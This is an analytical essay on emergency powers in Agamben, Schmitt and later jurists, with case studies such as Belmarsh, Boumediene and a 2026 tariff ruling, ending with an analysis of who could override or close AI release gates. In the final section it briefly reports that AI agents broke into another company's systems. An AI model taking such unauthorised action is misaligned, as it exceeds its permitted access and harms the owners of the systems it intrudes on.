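Lawyers say that a decree has the "force of law" when it binds people as a statute would, although no parliament passed it. Agamben noticed that the phrase separates the binding effect of law from law itself. He argues that in a state of exception this separation is complete. A norm stays valid but nobody applies it, while acts that are not law compel obedience as if they were. The Nazis never formally abolished the Weimar constitution, and Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, kept repeating that the Führer's words had the force of law. In the book, Agamben prints the phrase with "law" crossed out. He thinks that a revolutionary organisation, as well as a state, can claim this force once it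 is separated from law.

Agamben's model for such a situation is the *iustitium* of the Roman republic. When the Senate thought the republic was in danger, it could pass an emergency resolution calling on the consuls, and in some cases every citizen, to do whatever was necessary to save it. The resolution rested on a finding of *tumultus*, or serious disorder. Such a finding could lead to the proclamation of a iustitium. Roman grammarians explained the word by analogy with *solstitium*, the solstice, because the law stands still in a iustitium as the sun does at the solstice.

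Cicero asked for a *iustitium*, a suspension of the law, when Mark Antony's army was marching on Rome. The magistrates needed freedom from legal restrictions, above all from the rule that they could not put a citizen to death without a judgment of the people. Agamben therefore thinks some translators miss the point when they render the word as a legal holiday, as though the courts were merely closing.

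Suppose a magistrate kills a citizen during a iustitium. He is not carrying out the law, because the law is suspended. Agamben says that for the same reason he is not breaking it, and that he is not making a new law either. Agamben calls this "un-executing" the law. The killing takes place in a legal void and is, at that moment, a bare fact, which is what Agamben means by a zone where acts are neither lawful nor unlawful. He also takes the iustitium to show that the state of exception differs from dictatorship, since the Roman dictator was a magistrate with a legal appointment, while the iustitium appointed nobody and only suspended the laws that constrained those already in office.

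Historians have asked whether such a magistrate could later stand trial for homicide, and the Romans did not consider the question settled. In 63 BC Cicero had conspirators executed without trial under an emergency resolution. Five years later a hostile tribune passed a law against anyone who had executed a citizen without trial, and Cicero went into exile. His enemies had political motives, but the episode suggests that an act's escape from legal classification can be temporary. Officials who expect to answer for their actions later may behave differently.

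### The order of 13 November 2001

Agamben's main modern example is the military order that President George W. Bush issued two months after the September 11 attacks. It applied to any non-citizen whom the president had reason to believe was a member of al-Qaeda, had taken part in international terrorism, or had knowingly harboured someone who had. The order required the secretary of defence to detain such people, with no time limit. Any trial would be before a military commission, which could impose the death penalty. The order also stated that detainees could not seek a remedy in any American, foreign or international court.

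The Patriot Act, which Congress had already passed in October, let the attorney general detain foreigners he suspected of endangering national security, but he had to deport or charge them within seven days. According to Agamben, Bush's order was new because it erased the individual's legal status altogether. The Taliban fighters whom American forces captured in Afghanistan were not prisoners of war under the Geneva Conventions, nor were they accused of a crime under American law. They were only "detainees", and their detention was indefinite in its nature as well as its length, because no court controlled it. Agamben saw in them the bare life he had described six years before the attacks.

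The order shows both the appeal and the imprecision of Agamben's vocabulary. Bush claimed legal authority for it, citing his powers as commander in chief, the resolution in which Congress had authorised force a week after the attacks, and two sections of the federal code on military courts. The order even required humane treatment. A lawyer might therefore call it an aggressive use of written powers. Agamben would say that this is his point, since the order had a complete legal form and the people subject to it had no law to appeal to.

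Agamben went too far, however, in treating the detainees' lack of legal protection as a fact, when it was the government's position in a lawsuit. The Supreme Court had not yet ruled when his book came out in Italy in 2003, and it ruled against the government in June 2004.

### Where Agamben departs from Schmitt

Schmitt worked hard to keep the exception tied to law. Both types of dictatorship he describes refer to a constitution, either the existing one or one still to come, and his sovereign remains partly inside the legal order even while suspending it.

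Agamben calls these connections fictions. Humphreys (2006) explains in *Legalizing Lawlessness* that Agamben opposes two groups of jurists. One group holds that necessity is itself a source of law, so the exception lies inside the legal system, as it does in human rights treaties that let a state suspend some rights in a public emergency. The other thinks the exception is simply a political fact outside the law. Agamben says the exception is neither inside nor outside the law, and that the two blur into each other at its edge. But he insists that this is a space without law, and that Schmitt's attempt to bring it within the law mainly gives the state's own violence legal cover.

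Agamben's argument depends on how long the exception lasts. Schmitt justified suspending a norm by the prospect of applying it again once order returned. If the exception never ends, nobody will apply the norm again, and the justification fails. This seems right about cases like the decree of February 1933, but it does not show that every exception must lose its connection to the law. Where a parliament can end the emergency powers and does so, the suspended rules apply again, and Schmitt's account of commissarial dictatorship still holds.

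The two men also want opposite things. Schmitt wanted a sovereign who could restore order. Agamben asks for neither such a sovereign nor better emergency statutes. He follows Benjamin in wanting to cut the tie between law and violence, and he ends the Paris lecture by asking what it means to act politically, which gives readers very little in the way of a reform to support. Brännström's *How I learned to stop worrying and use the legal argument* criticises the idea of law behind this position as rigid, and its title suggests that she would use legal argument instead.

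Writers who draw on both Schmitt and Agamben sometimes blur the difference between them. *AI and Constitutive Power*, a 2026 essay in Naked Punch, discusses the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, a document of values for the model to follow. It credits Agamben with locating sovereignty in the capacity to establish or suspend a constitutional framework, and describes Anthropic as exercising such power over its model. But who decides is Schmitt's question, and Agamben was more worried about what happens when officials no longer need anyone to make a dramatic decision.

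### The pandemic essays

Agamben applied his theory to the Covid-19 epidemic in a short article, "The Invention of an Epidemic", published on 26 February 2020. By then Italy had sealed off eleven northern towns under an emergency decree. Agamben quoted a statement from Italy's National Research Council that most infections were mild and that about 4 per cent of patients needed intensive care. He concluded that the measures were irrational and unfounded. He suggested that governments had exhausted terrorism as a reason for exceptional powers and had found an ideal pretext in an epidemic.

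Replies came within days. The French philosopher Jean-Luc Nancy, an old friend, pointed out that ordinary flu has a vaccine and this virus had none. He added that when doctors told him almost thirty years earlier that he needed a heart transplant, Agamben was one of the few people to advise against it. Nancy would probably have died if he had followed that advice. He thought governments were merely carrying out what a technically interconnected world had made necessary. Roberto Esposito, another Italian philosopher of biopolitics (the politics of managing life and health), wrote that Italy's public authorities looked more like they were breaking down than taking totalitarian control. Anastasia Berg, writing in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in March, disputed Agamben's account of why people complied. She argued that they were giving up company for the sake of others they loved, not out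 of attachment to mere survival.

Agamben answered his critics in "Clarifications" on 17 March, a week after Italy went into national lockdown. He now said the question was what the epidemic did to ethics and politics, not how serious the disease was. He argued that Italians had shown they believed in nothing except bare life, and that for its sake they had given up work, friendship and even funerals for their dead. In April he returned to his earlier theme, writing that jurists were keeping quiet while emergency decrees replaced legislation, and that the prime minister's words seemed to have the immediate force of law, as people once said of the Führer's. When he collected the essays as a book, he added that it made no difference to the argument whether the pandemic was real or simulated.

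That last reply is the most damaging, because his first article relied on the claim that the danger was slight. Italy had recorded more than 70,000 deaths from the virus by the end of 2020. A theory that treats the size of the danger as irrelevant gives us no way to tell a real reason for a lockdown from a pretext, and most people judge a lockdown by that difference.

He had a stronger case about the decrees. In the first months, the Italian government imposed severe restrictions through decrees of the prime minister, with little involvement from parliament, and it extended the state of emergency several times. Many jurists who thought the lockdown justified were also uneasy about this. But the emergency ended on 31 March 2022, after 26 months, and the government lifted most of the remaining restrictions over the following months. Italy's experience partly supports a prediction that such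 powers outlast their first justification, but not a prediction that they become permanent.

### Objections and what can be said in reply

Scholars had been making related criticisms for years, including that Agamben flattens very different events into a single story. His examples include an earthquake in Italy in 1908, strikes in Britain in 1920, Roosevelt's emergency powers in the Depression and the Nazi dictatorship. The differences would have been obvious to the people affected. Inconsistent terminology adds to the problem. There are two English versions of the Paris lecture, and in almost every sentence where *State of Exception* uses "exception", the other uses "emergency", as though the words meant the same.

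Agamben's comparison of Guantánamo with the Nazi camps caused the most offence. He had called the camp the fundamental political model of the modern West. In a 2004 interview with the journalist Ulrich Raulff, he explained that he was comparing legal situations, since both groups of prisoners had lost every legal status. This reasonably defends a narrow claim, but the prisoners' legal situation is only one of the things that matter about a death camp. Norris, in *The exemplary exception*, sees a deeper problem in Agamben's reliance on Schmitt's view of political judgement. If such judgements are decisions in Schmitt's sense, then choosing the camp as the example that represents all the others also looks like a decision, and it is hard to see how anyone could argue with it.

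Humphreys, an otherwise sympathetic reader, complains that Agamben says little about the separation of powers and nothing about judges. He describes two rulings from 2004. In Britain, the Law Lords accepted that there was an emergency but held that detaining foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial was disproportionate and discriminatory. In *Rasul v. Bush*, the US Supreme Court held that prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge their detention before a federal court. If the exception were simply a space without law, neither case could have succeeded.

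Humphreys thought neither judgment was decisive. Parliament replaced detention in Britain with house arrest and electronic tagging. In December 2005 the US Congress passed a law that stopped the courts from hearing new petitions of this kind from Guantánamo, so that, as he observes, a victory in court led to a larger legal void. The Supreme Court then ruled in 2006 that Bush's military commissions were unlawful, and in 2008 that the prisoners had a constitutional right to have a judge review their detention, which Congress could not take away by an ordinary statute. The prison still held 15 men in early 2025, some of whom had never been charged. Agamben was wrong that the law could not reach these prisoners, but it reached them slowly and did not always free them.

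Jef Huysmans, a scholar of international relations, made a broader version of the complaint in "The Jargon of Exception" (2008). He argued that Schmitt and Agamben both picture politics as sovereign power facing a mass of individuals, with nothing in between. This picture leaves out unions, parties, churches, newspapers and campaigning lawyers, and the conflicts through which they have won rights and limited governments. The British and American cases support him, since they reached court only because lawyers and organisations brought them. Agamben's best answer is probably that the interwar French parliament was full of such parties and interests and still handed over its powers.

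The hardest objection to answer is that nothing seems to count against the thesis. Wendell Kisner, in *Agamben, Hegel, and the State of Exception*, argues that Agamben treats the exception as the hidden ground of liberal democracy, which persists in the modern state whatever happens on the surface. On this reading, the exception is still present but hidden when France stops using Article 16, and a court that restores a right only changes the form power takes. *The Discreet Charm of the “Anarchist Sublime”*, an essay on *Homo Sacer*, makes a similar point about history. Agamben finds the same structure in archaic Rome and in the present, which leaves very little that any particular event could change.

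One can concede part of this without giving up the whole thesis. Vatter (2013) allows that the experiment in *Homo Sacer* may be flawed, but credits it with giving readers new ways to orient their thinking about the present. Humphreys likewise thought lawyers could follow up the book's suggestions with more precise tools. The useful part of the thesis describes how a government takes a power for one crisis, uses it in another, and eventually writes it into ordinary law, while its opponents come to rely on it too. One can check each step against the statute book. France in 2017 fits this pattern, while Italy in 2022 mostly does not.

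## The dispute among jurists over whether law can govern emergencies

The lawyers who returned to Schmitt after the attacks of September 2001 wanted to know whether law still constrains an executive that claims an emergency, so they argued constantly about judges, a subject Agamben had said little about. Kelsen had held on theoretical grounds that law does constrain the executive, but these lawyers also had a century of court rulings to argue over.

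### Black holes and grey holes

Much of the dispute uses the terms "legal black hole" and "grey hole", which *Legal Holes* (2009) traces to a 2004 article about Guantánamo by Johan Steyn, one of Britain's Law Lords, and to a 2006 book by the legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus. A legal black hole is an area in which law does not control what officials do, as when no court will hear a prisoner. In a grey hole there are some legal controls, but they are so weak that officials can do more or less as they like, as when a prisoner gets a hearing but has no real chance to contest the case against him.

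Dyzenhaus begins *The Constitution of Law* with apartheid South Africa. A 1963 statute let the police detain people for interrogation for up to ninety days, or until they had answered "satisfactorily". Albie Sachs, a detainee who later became a judge of the Constitutional Court, asked for something to read. Two judges sided with him because depriving an unconvicted man of books would be punishment, and they doubted that parliament had intended that. The highest court reversed them, holding that the statute was plainly meant to put psychological pressure on detainees.

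South Africa's highest court gave full legal reasons for its ruling. It followed *Liversidge v. Anderson* (1942), in which the House of Lords had held that a wartime minister could detain people on his own say-so, although the regulation required him to have "reasonable cause". Dyzenhaus thinks the South African ruling made the security forces feel they could torture detainees with impunity. The careful reasoning also helped the government claim that it respected the rule of law.

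### Vermeule and Posner's case that politics is the real constraint

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *Our Schmittian Administrative Law* (2009) that such holes are built into American administrative law and that any hope of getting rid of them is utopian.

Vermeule's main example is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which normally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it, and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, a reply to Vermeule, explains that he finds black holes in the Act's exceptions and grey holes in its flexible terms. For example, an agency may skip the comments if it has "good cause". A judge who would normally demand a strong reason may accept a weak one in the week after a terrorist attack, even though the Act's wording has not changed.

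Vermeule argues that judges will inevitably relax legal standards in emergencies. Like Schmitt, he starts from the limits of legislators' foresight, which lead them to write open-ended standards. A judge applying such a standard in a crisis knows less than the agency does and does not want to be responsible for a disaster, so she relaxes it. Congress could prevent this only by writing rigid rules, which would fail in the first unforeseen emergency. Vermeule's argument therefore assumes less than Schmitt's, since it requires only loose laws and cautious judges, not a president who stands above the law.

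Vermeule and Eric Posner, of the University of Chicago, extended the argument to Congress. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009) compares the responses to September 11 and the financial collapse of 2008. In both cases Congress delegated large new powers to the executive, and they think Schmitt's account of lawmaking explains this best. Their book *The Executive Unbound* (2010) concludes that the separation of powers no longer does much to restrain a president, because Congress acts too slowly and knows too little, and the courts usually act late.

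Posner and Vermeule think politics restrains a president, since he has to win elections and keep the public's trust, and can do very little if people think he is lying to them about a threat. He may therefore restrain himself in ways that people can see, for example by appointing members of the other party or letting an independent commission investigate him. Posner and Vermeule regard fear of dictatorship in a rich and educated democracy as mostly exaggerated.

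This is a serious argument, but politics protects some people much better than others. The American law professor Cass Sunstein, whose work Dyzenhaus discusses, points out that a government loses few votes by taking away the liberty of a small group. Foreign prisoners cannot vote. Voters also cannot punish what they do not know about, and governments keep more secrets about national security than about anything else. In addition, people often decide whether to trust a president by asking whether he has broken the law. If so, some of what Posner and Vermeule count as political restraint depends on legal restraint.

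### What happens when researchers count cases

Researchers can test Vermeule's prediction that courts defer substantially to agencies during emergencies. *Regulatory Pluralism Empirical Analysis* (2023) modelled this deference and found no support for the prediction. It also found that people who sue the government choose courts where they expect to win, which complicates the result because a sympathetic judge in one of those courts tells us little about how the average judge would have ruled. *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* (2022) likewise finds judges willing to hold agencies to the Act's standards in an emergency, and increasingly aware of presidential control and the harm it can do to vulnerable people.

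A writer at Law & Liberty looked briefly at the "good cause" exemption and found a pattern "quite at odds" with his expectation that governments apply it too loosely in a crisis and that courts let them. He declined to call this brief look research.

Vermeule has a partial defence. As *From executive to administration* (2008) noted, he said early on that he would concentrate on national security emergencies and leave aside economic crises and natural disasters. Studies that include pandemic rules or financial regulation therefore test a broader claim than he made in that article. But he and Posner included the financial crisis in their evidence soon afterwards, so he cannot easily dismiss economic cases that contradict his view.

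### Dyzenhaus on why a little law can be worse than none

Dyzenhaus calls the record of judges in emergencies "at worst dismal, at best ambiguous", and he accepts that it largely supports Schmitt. But he argues that a bad record may only mean that judges failed to do something they could have done. In most of the cases he discusses, a dissenting judge or a lower court had shown how to do it.

He distinguishes the rule of law from rule *by* law. A government rules by law if it can point to a statute that authorises what it does. The rule of law also requires it to respect certain principles, such as that nobody should lose his liberty without a real chance to contest the reasons. A statute that let the police lock up anyone they disliked would be compatible with rule by law but not with the rule of law.

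That distinction is why Dyzenhaus thinks grey holes do more harm than black ones. A little legality, he writes, can be "more lethal to the rule of law than none". In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which concerned an American citizen whom the government held as an enemy combatant, Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the president could detain such people without authorisation from Congress. The leading opinion held that the resolution Congress passed after September 11 authorised the detention, and that the prisoner could contest it, though perhaps only before a military tribunal. Dyzenhaus dislikes both opinions, but he thinks Thomas's did less damage. Thomas admitted that the government was acting outside the law, while the leading opinion let it detain people on weak procedures and call the result lawful.

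Prisoners would probably disagree with Dyzenhaus that a bad hearing is worse than none, since a bad hearing at least gives them a transcript, a lawyer and a decision to appeal against. His ranking makes more sense when considering the effect on everybody else, who may stop worrying once they learn that the prisoners have had a hearing.

Other scholars have tried to rely less on judges. Bruce Ackerman, of Yale, proposed that a state of emergency should lapse quickly unless the legislature renews it, and that each renewal should need a larger majority than the last. Courts would step in if the executive ignored the scheme. Dyzenhaus objects that Ackerman designed the scheme because he does not trust judges to stand up to the executive in an emergency, yet relies on them to do so when the executive is already defying the law. The objection is good but not fatal, because a nervous judge would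 find it much easier to enforce a rule that 60 per cent of the legislature must approve a renewal by a set date than a rule that detention must be reasonable.

Oren Gross suggested that officials who must break the law in a crisis should do so openly and then ask the public to forgive them. This would at least keep emergency measures from becoming part of ordinary law. Dyzenhaus thinks officials would soon learn to expect forgiveness. A statute that pardoned them every time would then differ little from one that exempted them from the law in advance.

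Dyzenhaus himself proposes that legislatures write emergency statutes that let judges check what officials do, and set up bodies that can do the checking well. An imperfect example is Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a tribunal that can examine secret evidence. He says that because of SIAC, the foreigners whom Britain detained after 2001 were not entirely in a legal black hole. But the proposal depends on the legislature's cooperation, and a legislature that wants to create a black hole can usually draft a statute that does so.

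### Scheppele on emergencies that work through law

Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of law and sociology, studied how governments handled emergencies after 2001. On her account, they mostly worked through law by passing statutes, issuing regulations and citing international obligations, and hardly any announced that they had suspended a constitution.

Scheppele (2004), in *Law in a Time of Emergency*, connects the Bush administration's response to the September 11 attacks with the Cold War, when the United States built up a large national security apparatus. Faced with a new enemy, the administration returned to Cold War habits. Scheppele's *Exceptions That Prove the Rule* (2010) is about how emergency government becomes part of everyday constitutional life. She has also emphasised the role of the United Nations Security Council, which within weeks of the attacks required every member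 state to pass measures against terrorism. Governments that already wanted harsher laws could then say they had a duty to pass them.

Britain's detention policy fits this description well. The official notice explaining it cited Security Council resolutions calling on states to deny safe haven to terrorists, summarised the court decisions that obstructed the policy, and set out the statutory power that would circumvent them. The policy relied heavily on law and hardly resembled the legal standstill Agamben describes.

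If Scheppele is right, the more useful questions about an emergency measure are who wrote the legal authority for it, how long that authority lasts and who can challenge it. Whether the authority exists will often be the wrong test, since a competent government will make sure that it has some. Her account also makes the holes look less inevitable than Vermeule thinks, because the people who drafted these powers could have drafted them differently.

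### The Belmarsh case, 2004

Part 4 of Britain's Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let the home secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely if he reasonably suspected them of terrorism and could not deport them. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled that a state may not send people to countries where they face torture, and British courts had ruled that it may not hold people for deportation if it has no prospect of deporting them. The government therefore had to derogate from (formally opt out of) the right to liberty in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention permits this only in a war or other "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires.

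Nine men, most of them held in Belmarsh prison in London, challenged their detention. The attorney general argued that whether there was an emergency and how to respond were both political questions, so judges should leave them to ministers and Parliament.

In *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the House of Lords considered whether there was an emergency separately from how the government had responded to it. Lord Bingham accepted that there was an emergency, though "not without misgiving". He had not seen the secret evidence, which the attorney general had declined to show the Lords, but he thought a prediction about what terrorists might do was a political judgement that deserved great weight. He refused to defer in the same way on the response, because he considered protecting liberty a proper job for a court.

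The government had a weak case on that second question. Its own evidence showed that British citizens were also involved in terrorism, but the power did not apply to them. Foreign suspects were free to leave for any country that would take them, and one of the nine had gone to France, which was hard to reconcile with the claim that they were too dangerous to be at large. One detainee was already out on bail, with an electronic tag and a ban on mobile phones and computers, so there were evidently other ways to control suspects. Britain was the only one of the 45 countries in the Council of Europe to have derogated from the right to liberty.

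*Restraining executive power* (2004) records that the Lords ruled against the government by eight to one, with Lord Walker dissenting. They quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention, because the power was disproportionate and discriminated by nationality.

The declaration did not free anybody, though, because British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Four days later a Home Office minister reminded the House of Lords that Parliament remained sovereign and would decide whether to change the law (Hansard, 2004). Most of the men stayed in custody for almost three more months. In March 2005, as *A. v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005) describes, a new statute replaced detention with tagging and house arrest. It applied to British citizens too, so the government had answered the complaint about discrimination partly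 by making more people subject to restrictions.

### Boumediene v. Bush, 2008

The American case was about whether the prisoners at Guantánamo could challenge their detention in court. Congress had passed statutes in 2005 and 2006 to keep judges from hearing their petitions for habeas corpus, the old procedure by which a prisoner makes his jailer justify holding him. The government argued that foreigners it held outside American territory had no constitutional right to habeas corpus, and that a military tribunal followed by a limited appeal was enough in any case.

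The Supreme Court rejected both arguments on 12 June 2008, by five votes to four. Constitutional Law Reporter quotes the best-known line from Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion, that the laws and the constitution "remain in force, in extraordinary times". The ruling is harder for Vermeule to explain than an ordinary defeat for a president, because the case concerned national security and foreign enemies, and Congress was on the president's side.

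The executive complied with the judgment. Later that year a federal judge examined the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene, the Algerian for whom the case is named, and ordered the government to release him and four others. Boumediene left for France in May 2009, after more than seven years at the prison.

But JURIST's *Supreme Court rules Guantanamo detainees have habeas corpus privilege* (2008) reported that Kennedy expressly did not say what law governed the detention itself. The lower courts also had to decide how much evidence the government needed, and from 2010 the appeals court in Washington settled these questions largely in the government's favour. Prisoners could still get a hearing, but they seldom won. One could reasonably call this a grey hole, even though the ruling is famous as a victory for the rule of law. In his introduction to *Sovereignty, Emergency, Legality*, Austin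 Sarat doubts that even decisions like this can resolve the tension between sovereignty and legality.

Still, the case also counts against Dyzenhaus's ranking. The military tribunals at Guantánamo were the kind of thin procedure that he thinks does the most harm, because it makes detention look lawful. But having a procedure at all gave the Court something to assess, and the Court found it too weak to replace habeas corpus.

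### The tariff ruling, 2026

In 2025 President Trump declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets a president regulate various kinds of foreign commerce in an emergency. Two groups of companies sued.

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs. TechNews' *Supreme Court overturns Trump IEEPA tariffs* (2026) lists the majority as Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote the opinion, and Justices Gorsuch, Barrett, Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson. Trump had appointed two of them. The majority claimed to know only what the statute allowed. "We claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs," they wrote, in a passage that Padfield quotes in *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff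 Ruling* (2026).

Vermeule could fairly say that this was not the kind of emergency he meant, since nobody thought a trade deficit was about to kill people. A dispute like Anthropic's 2026 litigation with the government, in which officials invoked national security, is closer to the cases he had in mind. But the president had described both problems in this case as foreign threats and used a statute written for national emergencies. The Court had also stopped his central economic policy, and lawyers who wanted an example of it stopping a president on something that important had usually gone back to the steel seizure case of 1952.

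Complying with this ruling is more complicated than releasing a prisoner. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, notes that the justices did not say whether or how the government should repay importers, who had paid more than $200 billion according to a 2025 estimate. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting, warned that the government might have to refund billions to companies that had already passed the cost on to their customers. A government could obey the ruling by no longer collecting the tariffs and still fight over the refunds for years. A president who loses under one Act can also turn to other statutes in which Congress has granted tariff powers, though some of them limit the rate or duration.

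### What each side has to concede

Vermeule and Posner have to give up the idea that courts do not matter during an emergency. Britain and the United States still saw al-Qaeda as a threat when these judges ruled, and the governments changed what they were doing. Politics alone does not explain these changes well, since the Belmarsh detainees had no votes and, in the American case, Congress had twice passed laws against the prisoners. The claim that such holes are inevitable also looks weaker because 44 of the 45 governments in the Council of Europe had managed without one like Britain's.

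Dyzenhaus has to concede that the courts were slow. Most of the Belmarsh detainees had been in custody for three years when they won, and Boumediene for more than six. The remedy then depended on Parliament or an appeals court, which the judges did not control. A government that needs a power for only six months can therefore lose its case and still get most of what it wanted. Vermeule and Posner are right that during those months a prisoner can rely only on politics, if on anything.

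The rulings also separate the two decisions that Schmitt gave to his sovereign, whether there is an emergency and what to do about it. In the Belmarsh case, the Lords left the first to the government and reviewed the second. In the tariffs case, the Supreme Court similarly left the president's declarations of emergency alone but held that he had used a power he did not have. Neither government was sovereign by Schmitt's definition, but both kept the power to say when an emergency begins. An executive can do a great deal with that power if the statute behind it is broad enough.

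## What the theories predict about a release gate for AI

Schmitt, Agamben and the lawyers who argued with them wrote about presidents, prisoners and tariffs. A release gate, by contrast, concerns software that a private company holds, so a prediction about it depends on who has the model and what they want to do with it. Much of what people expect "the sovereign" to do with AI comes from assumptions about those facts rather than from Schmitt.

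### Why "they would simply override it" does not follow

Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. That is no guide to how often sovereigns make exceptions, just as one can define a referee as the person who may abandon a match and have no idea how many matches referees abandon. To conclude that the people in charge would override a gate, one has to add at least five premises:

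1. The gate stands in somebody's way. If a model passes its tests, nobody has anything to override.
2. That person thinks waiting is worse than releasing, perhaps because a rival is about to get ahead or an attack has begun.
3. An override looks better to him than the alternatives, such as a waiver, a new threshold or a release to a few vetted users.
4. He has the means. He needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the model), enough computers to run it, and staff who will do as he asks.
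5. Nobody stops him in time.

All five steps may be plausible, but if each had an 80 per cent chance (an invented figure) of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold only about a third of the time. Someone can therefore find every step likely and still be wrong to expect an override.

Schmitt's argument mainly supports the third premise. If no legislator can foresee every emergency, a waiver clause will eventually fail to cover what somebody wants. His argument is much less helpful on motive. An attack starts on a particular day and usually ends, but a race against another company or country can go on for years. A waiver granted because of a race therefore has no natural end, so it fits Agamben's theory better. An attack or a race can also be a reason to keep the gate. A minister under attack may fear that the attackers will steal the model, and a chief executive in a race may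 fear what a public disaster would do to his company.

Heller's reply to Schmitt is useful on the question of means, because a chief executive depends on an organisation at least as much as a head of state does, and his engineers can resign and join a competitor.

### Four claims that could turn out false

With those premises added, the theories give four predictions that evidence could count against.

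1. The gate gives way when someone in authority calls the threat existential, meaning that the survival of the country or of humanity is at stake. This is Schmitt plus the five premises. It fails if a president or chief executive makes that claim, wants the model, and waits for the gate anyway.
2. The power over the gate lies with whoever can enforce a decision, whatever the documents say. This also comes from Schmitt. It fails if someone who has the model and the computers obeys someone who has only a legal title, such as a judge.
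3. A waiver outlasts the reason for it. This is Agamben's claim, and it fails if the waiver ends when the reason does.
4. Waivers follow written powers, somebody other than the person who granted them reviews them, and they end. This is the prediction closest to Dyzenhaus, although he argued that law *can* govern emergencies in this way and admitted that it often has not.

The claim about enforcement is easy to make true by definition, by waiting to see who gets their way and then calling that person the enforcer. To test the claim fairly, researchers have to write down beforehand what each party controls.

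The predictions also overlap. A minister who uses a waiver clause to meet an existential threat does what both Schmitt and Dyzenhaus would expect. Their predictions differ only when she wants something the clause does not allow. Agamben and Dyzenhaus disagree more directly, about whether a waiver will end.

### Closing a gate with the same power

Whoever decides on the exception can also block a model, although people who worry about overrides usually imagine a dangerous one being released. In the best-known American case of such a block, the commerce secretary sent Anthropic a letter about export controls in June 2026, and the company withdrew two models it had already released.

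*The Captured Exception*, an essay on the Substack blog harmoniousdiscourse, is the most detailed attempt to interpret that letter using Schmitt and Agamben. Ten days before the letter, the president had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licence. The essay argues that the two documents are consistent, because a government that declines to write a general rule stays free to decide each case as it likes. Most commentators saw a contradiction. The essay treats the order as Schmitt's norm and the letter as his exception. It also applies Agamben's "force of law" to the letter, which was not a statute but bound the company as if it were one.

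The essay's strongest passage uses the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who described ways in which a command can fail to be law. The essay finds four of them in the letter, which addressed one company, gave no published reason, contradicted the recent order, and demanded something impossible, because Anthropic could not check the nationality of every user in real time. The best defence the essay offers the government comes from John Locke, who thought the executive must sometimes act for the public good without legal authority, as when somebody pulls down a house to stop a fire from spreading. But Locke also warned that when good rulers use this power, they set precedents that bad rulers can use.

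The essay is less convincing when it claims that "the exception has become the system". It reports that the letter cited an export regulation and a statute that exempts such decisions from much of the usual judicial review. That looks like one of Vermeule's black holes, a written power with very few limits, rather than a suspension of the legal order. The essay also infers a deliberate method from what may have been confusion. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes officials, intelligence agencies, AI companies and cloud providers as improvising during the same events. Fried points out in *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, that the government lifted the restriction within weeks.

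The prediction about existential threats is harder to apply because officials can close a gate as well as open one. A foreign attack may be a reason to release a model early, but a threat from the model itself is a reason to hold it back. Saying only that "the stakes will decide" therefore doesn't predict which they will do. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could bring tighter state control. A dangerous new capability, or a training run that officials learn about too late, would mostly give them reasons to close a gate. Military dependence on a model would push them towards opening one, and the Review expects the state to demand "override rights" in that case. The fourth, a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough, could give them reasons to do either.

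A government will also usually find it easier to close a gate than to open one, since a letter and a credible threat of penalties may be enough to stop a release. To release a model against its developer's wishes, officials would need the weights, the machines and people who know how to run them.

### Whether "exception" is still the right word

Diplomatic Courier's *It Will Feel Like Tuesday* reports that on 24 February 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its safety policy and abandoned the commitment that had defined the company since its founding. Even if this was a serious mistake, the company only changed its own rules and did not suspend any law.

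In the United States in 2026, no federal statute required a company to pass a safety review before releasing a model, so nobody could create a state of exception just by releasing one, however recklessly.

A looser sense of "exception" may describe more of what happens. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) criticises "AI exceptionalism", the belief that AI is so new that ordinary legal duties should not fully apply to it. For example, it argues that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, talk of "rogue" agents made a failure of corporate security look like an unpredictable quirk of the software. This resembles Agamben's idea of a norm that stays valid while nobody applies it. But a court can still apply an unused norm when somebody sues, and the paper points to familiar law on corporate responsibility and product safety that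 would cover such a case.

For most decisions about AI models, "waiver", "override" or "change of policy" is more accurate than "exception". That term is better kept for cases in which someone sets aside a legally required gate without having the authority to do so.

### Who could make a decision hold

The table compares the main candidates for Schmitt's deciding role in a country with courts and private AI companies. It includes cloud providers, which rent out the computers that many models run on, because The Cairo Review suggests they may become something like regulators.

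| Candidate | Force | Law | Model weights | Compute | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Armed forces and federal police | Emergency powers and orders to agencies | None without the company's help or a seizure | Government machines | Intelligence, filtered by staff |
| Defence or commerce minister | Armed forces (defence only) | Contracts, supplier bans, export licences | Perhaps a copy on a classified network | Some government machines | Intelligence and some test results |
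| Regulator | None | Approval or refusal, if a statute provides for it | None | None | What companies must report |
| Company chief | None | Company policy and contracts | Control, through staff | Owned or rented machines | The earliest and fullest test results |
| Company board | None | Can dismiss the chief | Only through management | Only through management | What management reports |
| Court | None of its own | Final rulings, once somebody sues | None | None | What the parties file |
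| Cloud provider | None | Contract terms | Perhaps a hosted copy | Owns the machines and can cut off access | Usage and security data |

No one in the table has every form of power. A president commands soldiers but probably has no copy of the model, while a chief executive has the model but cannot arrest anyone.

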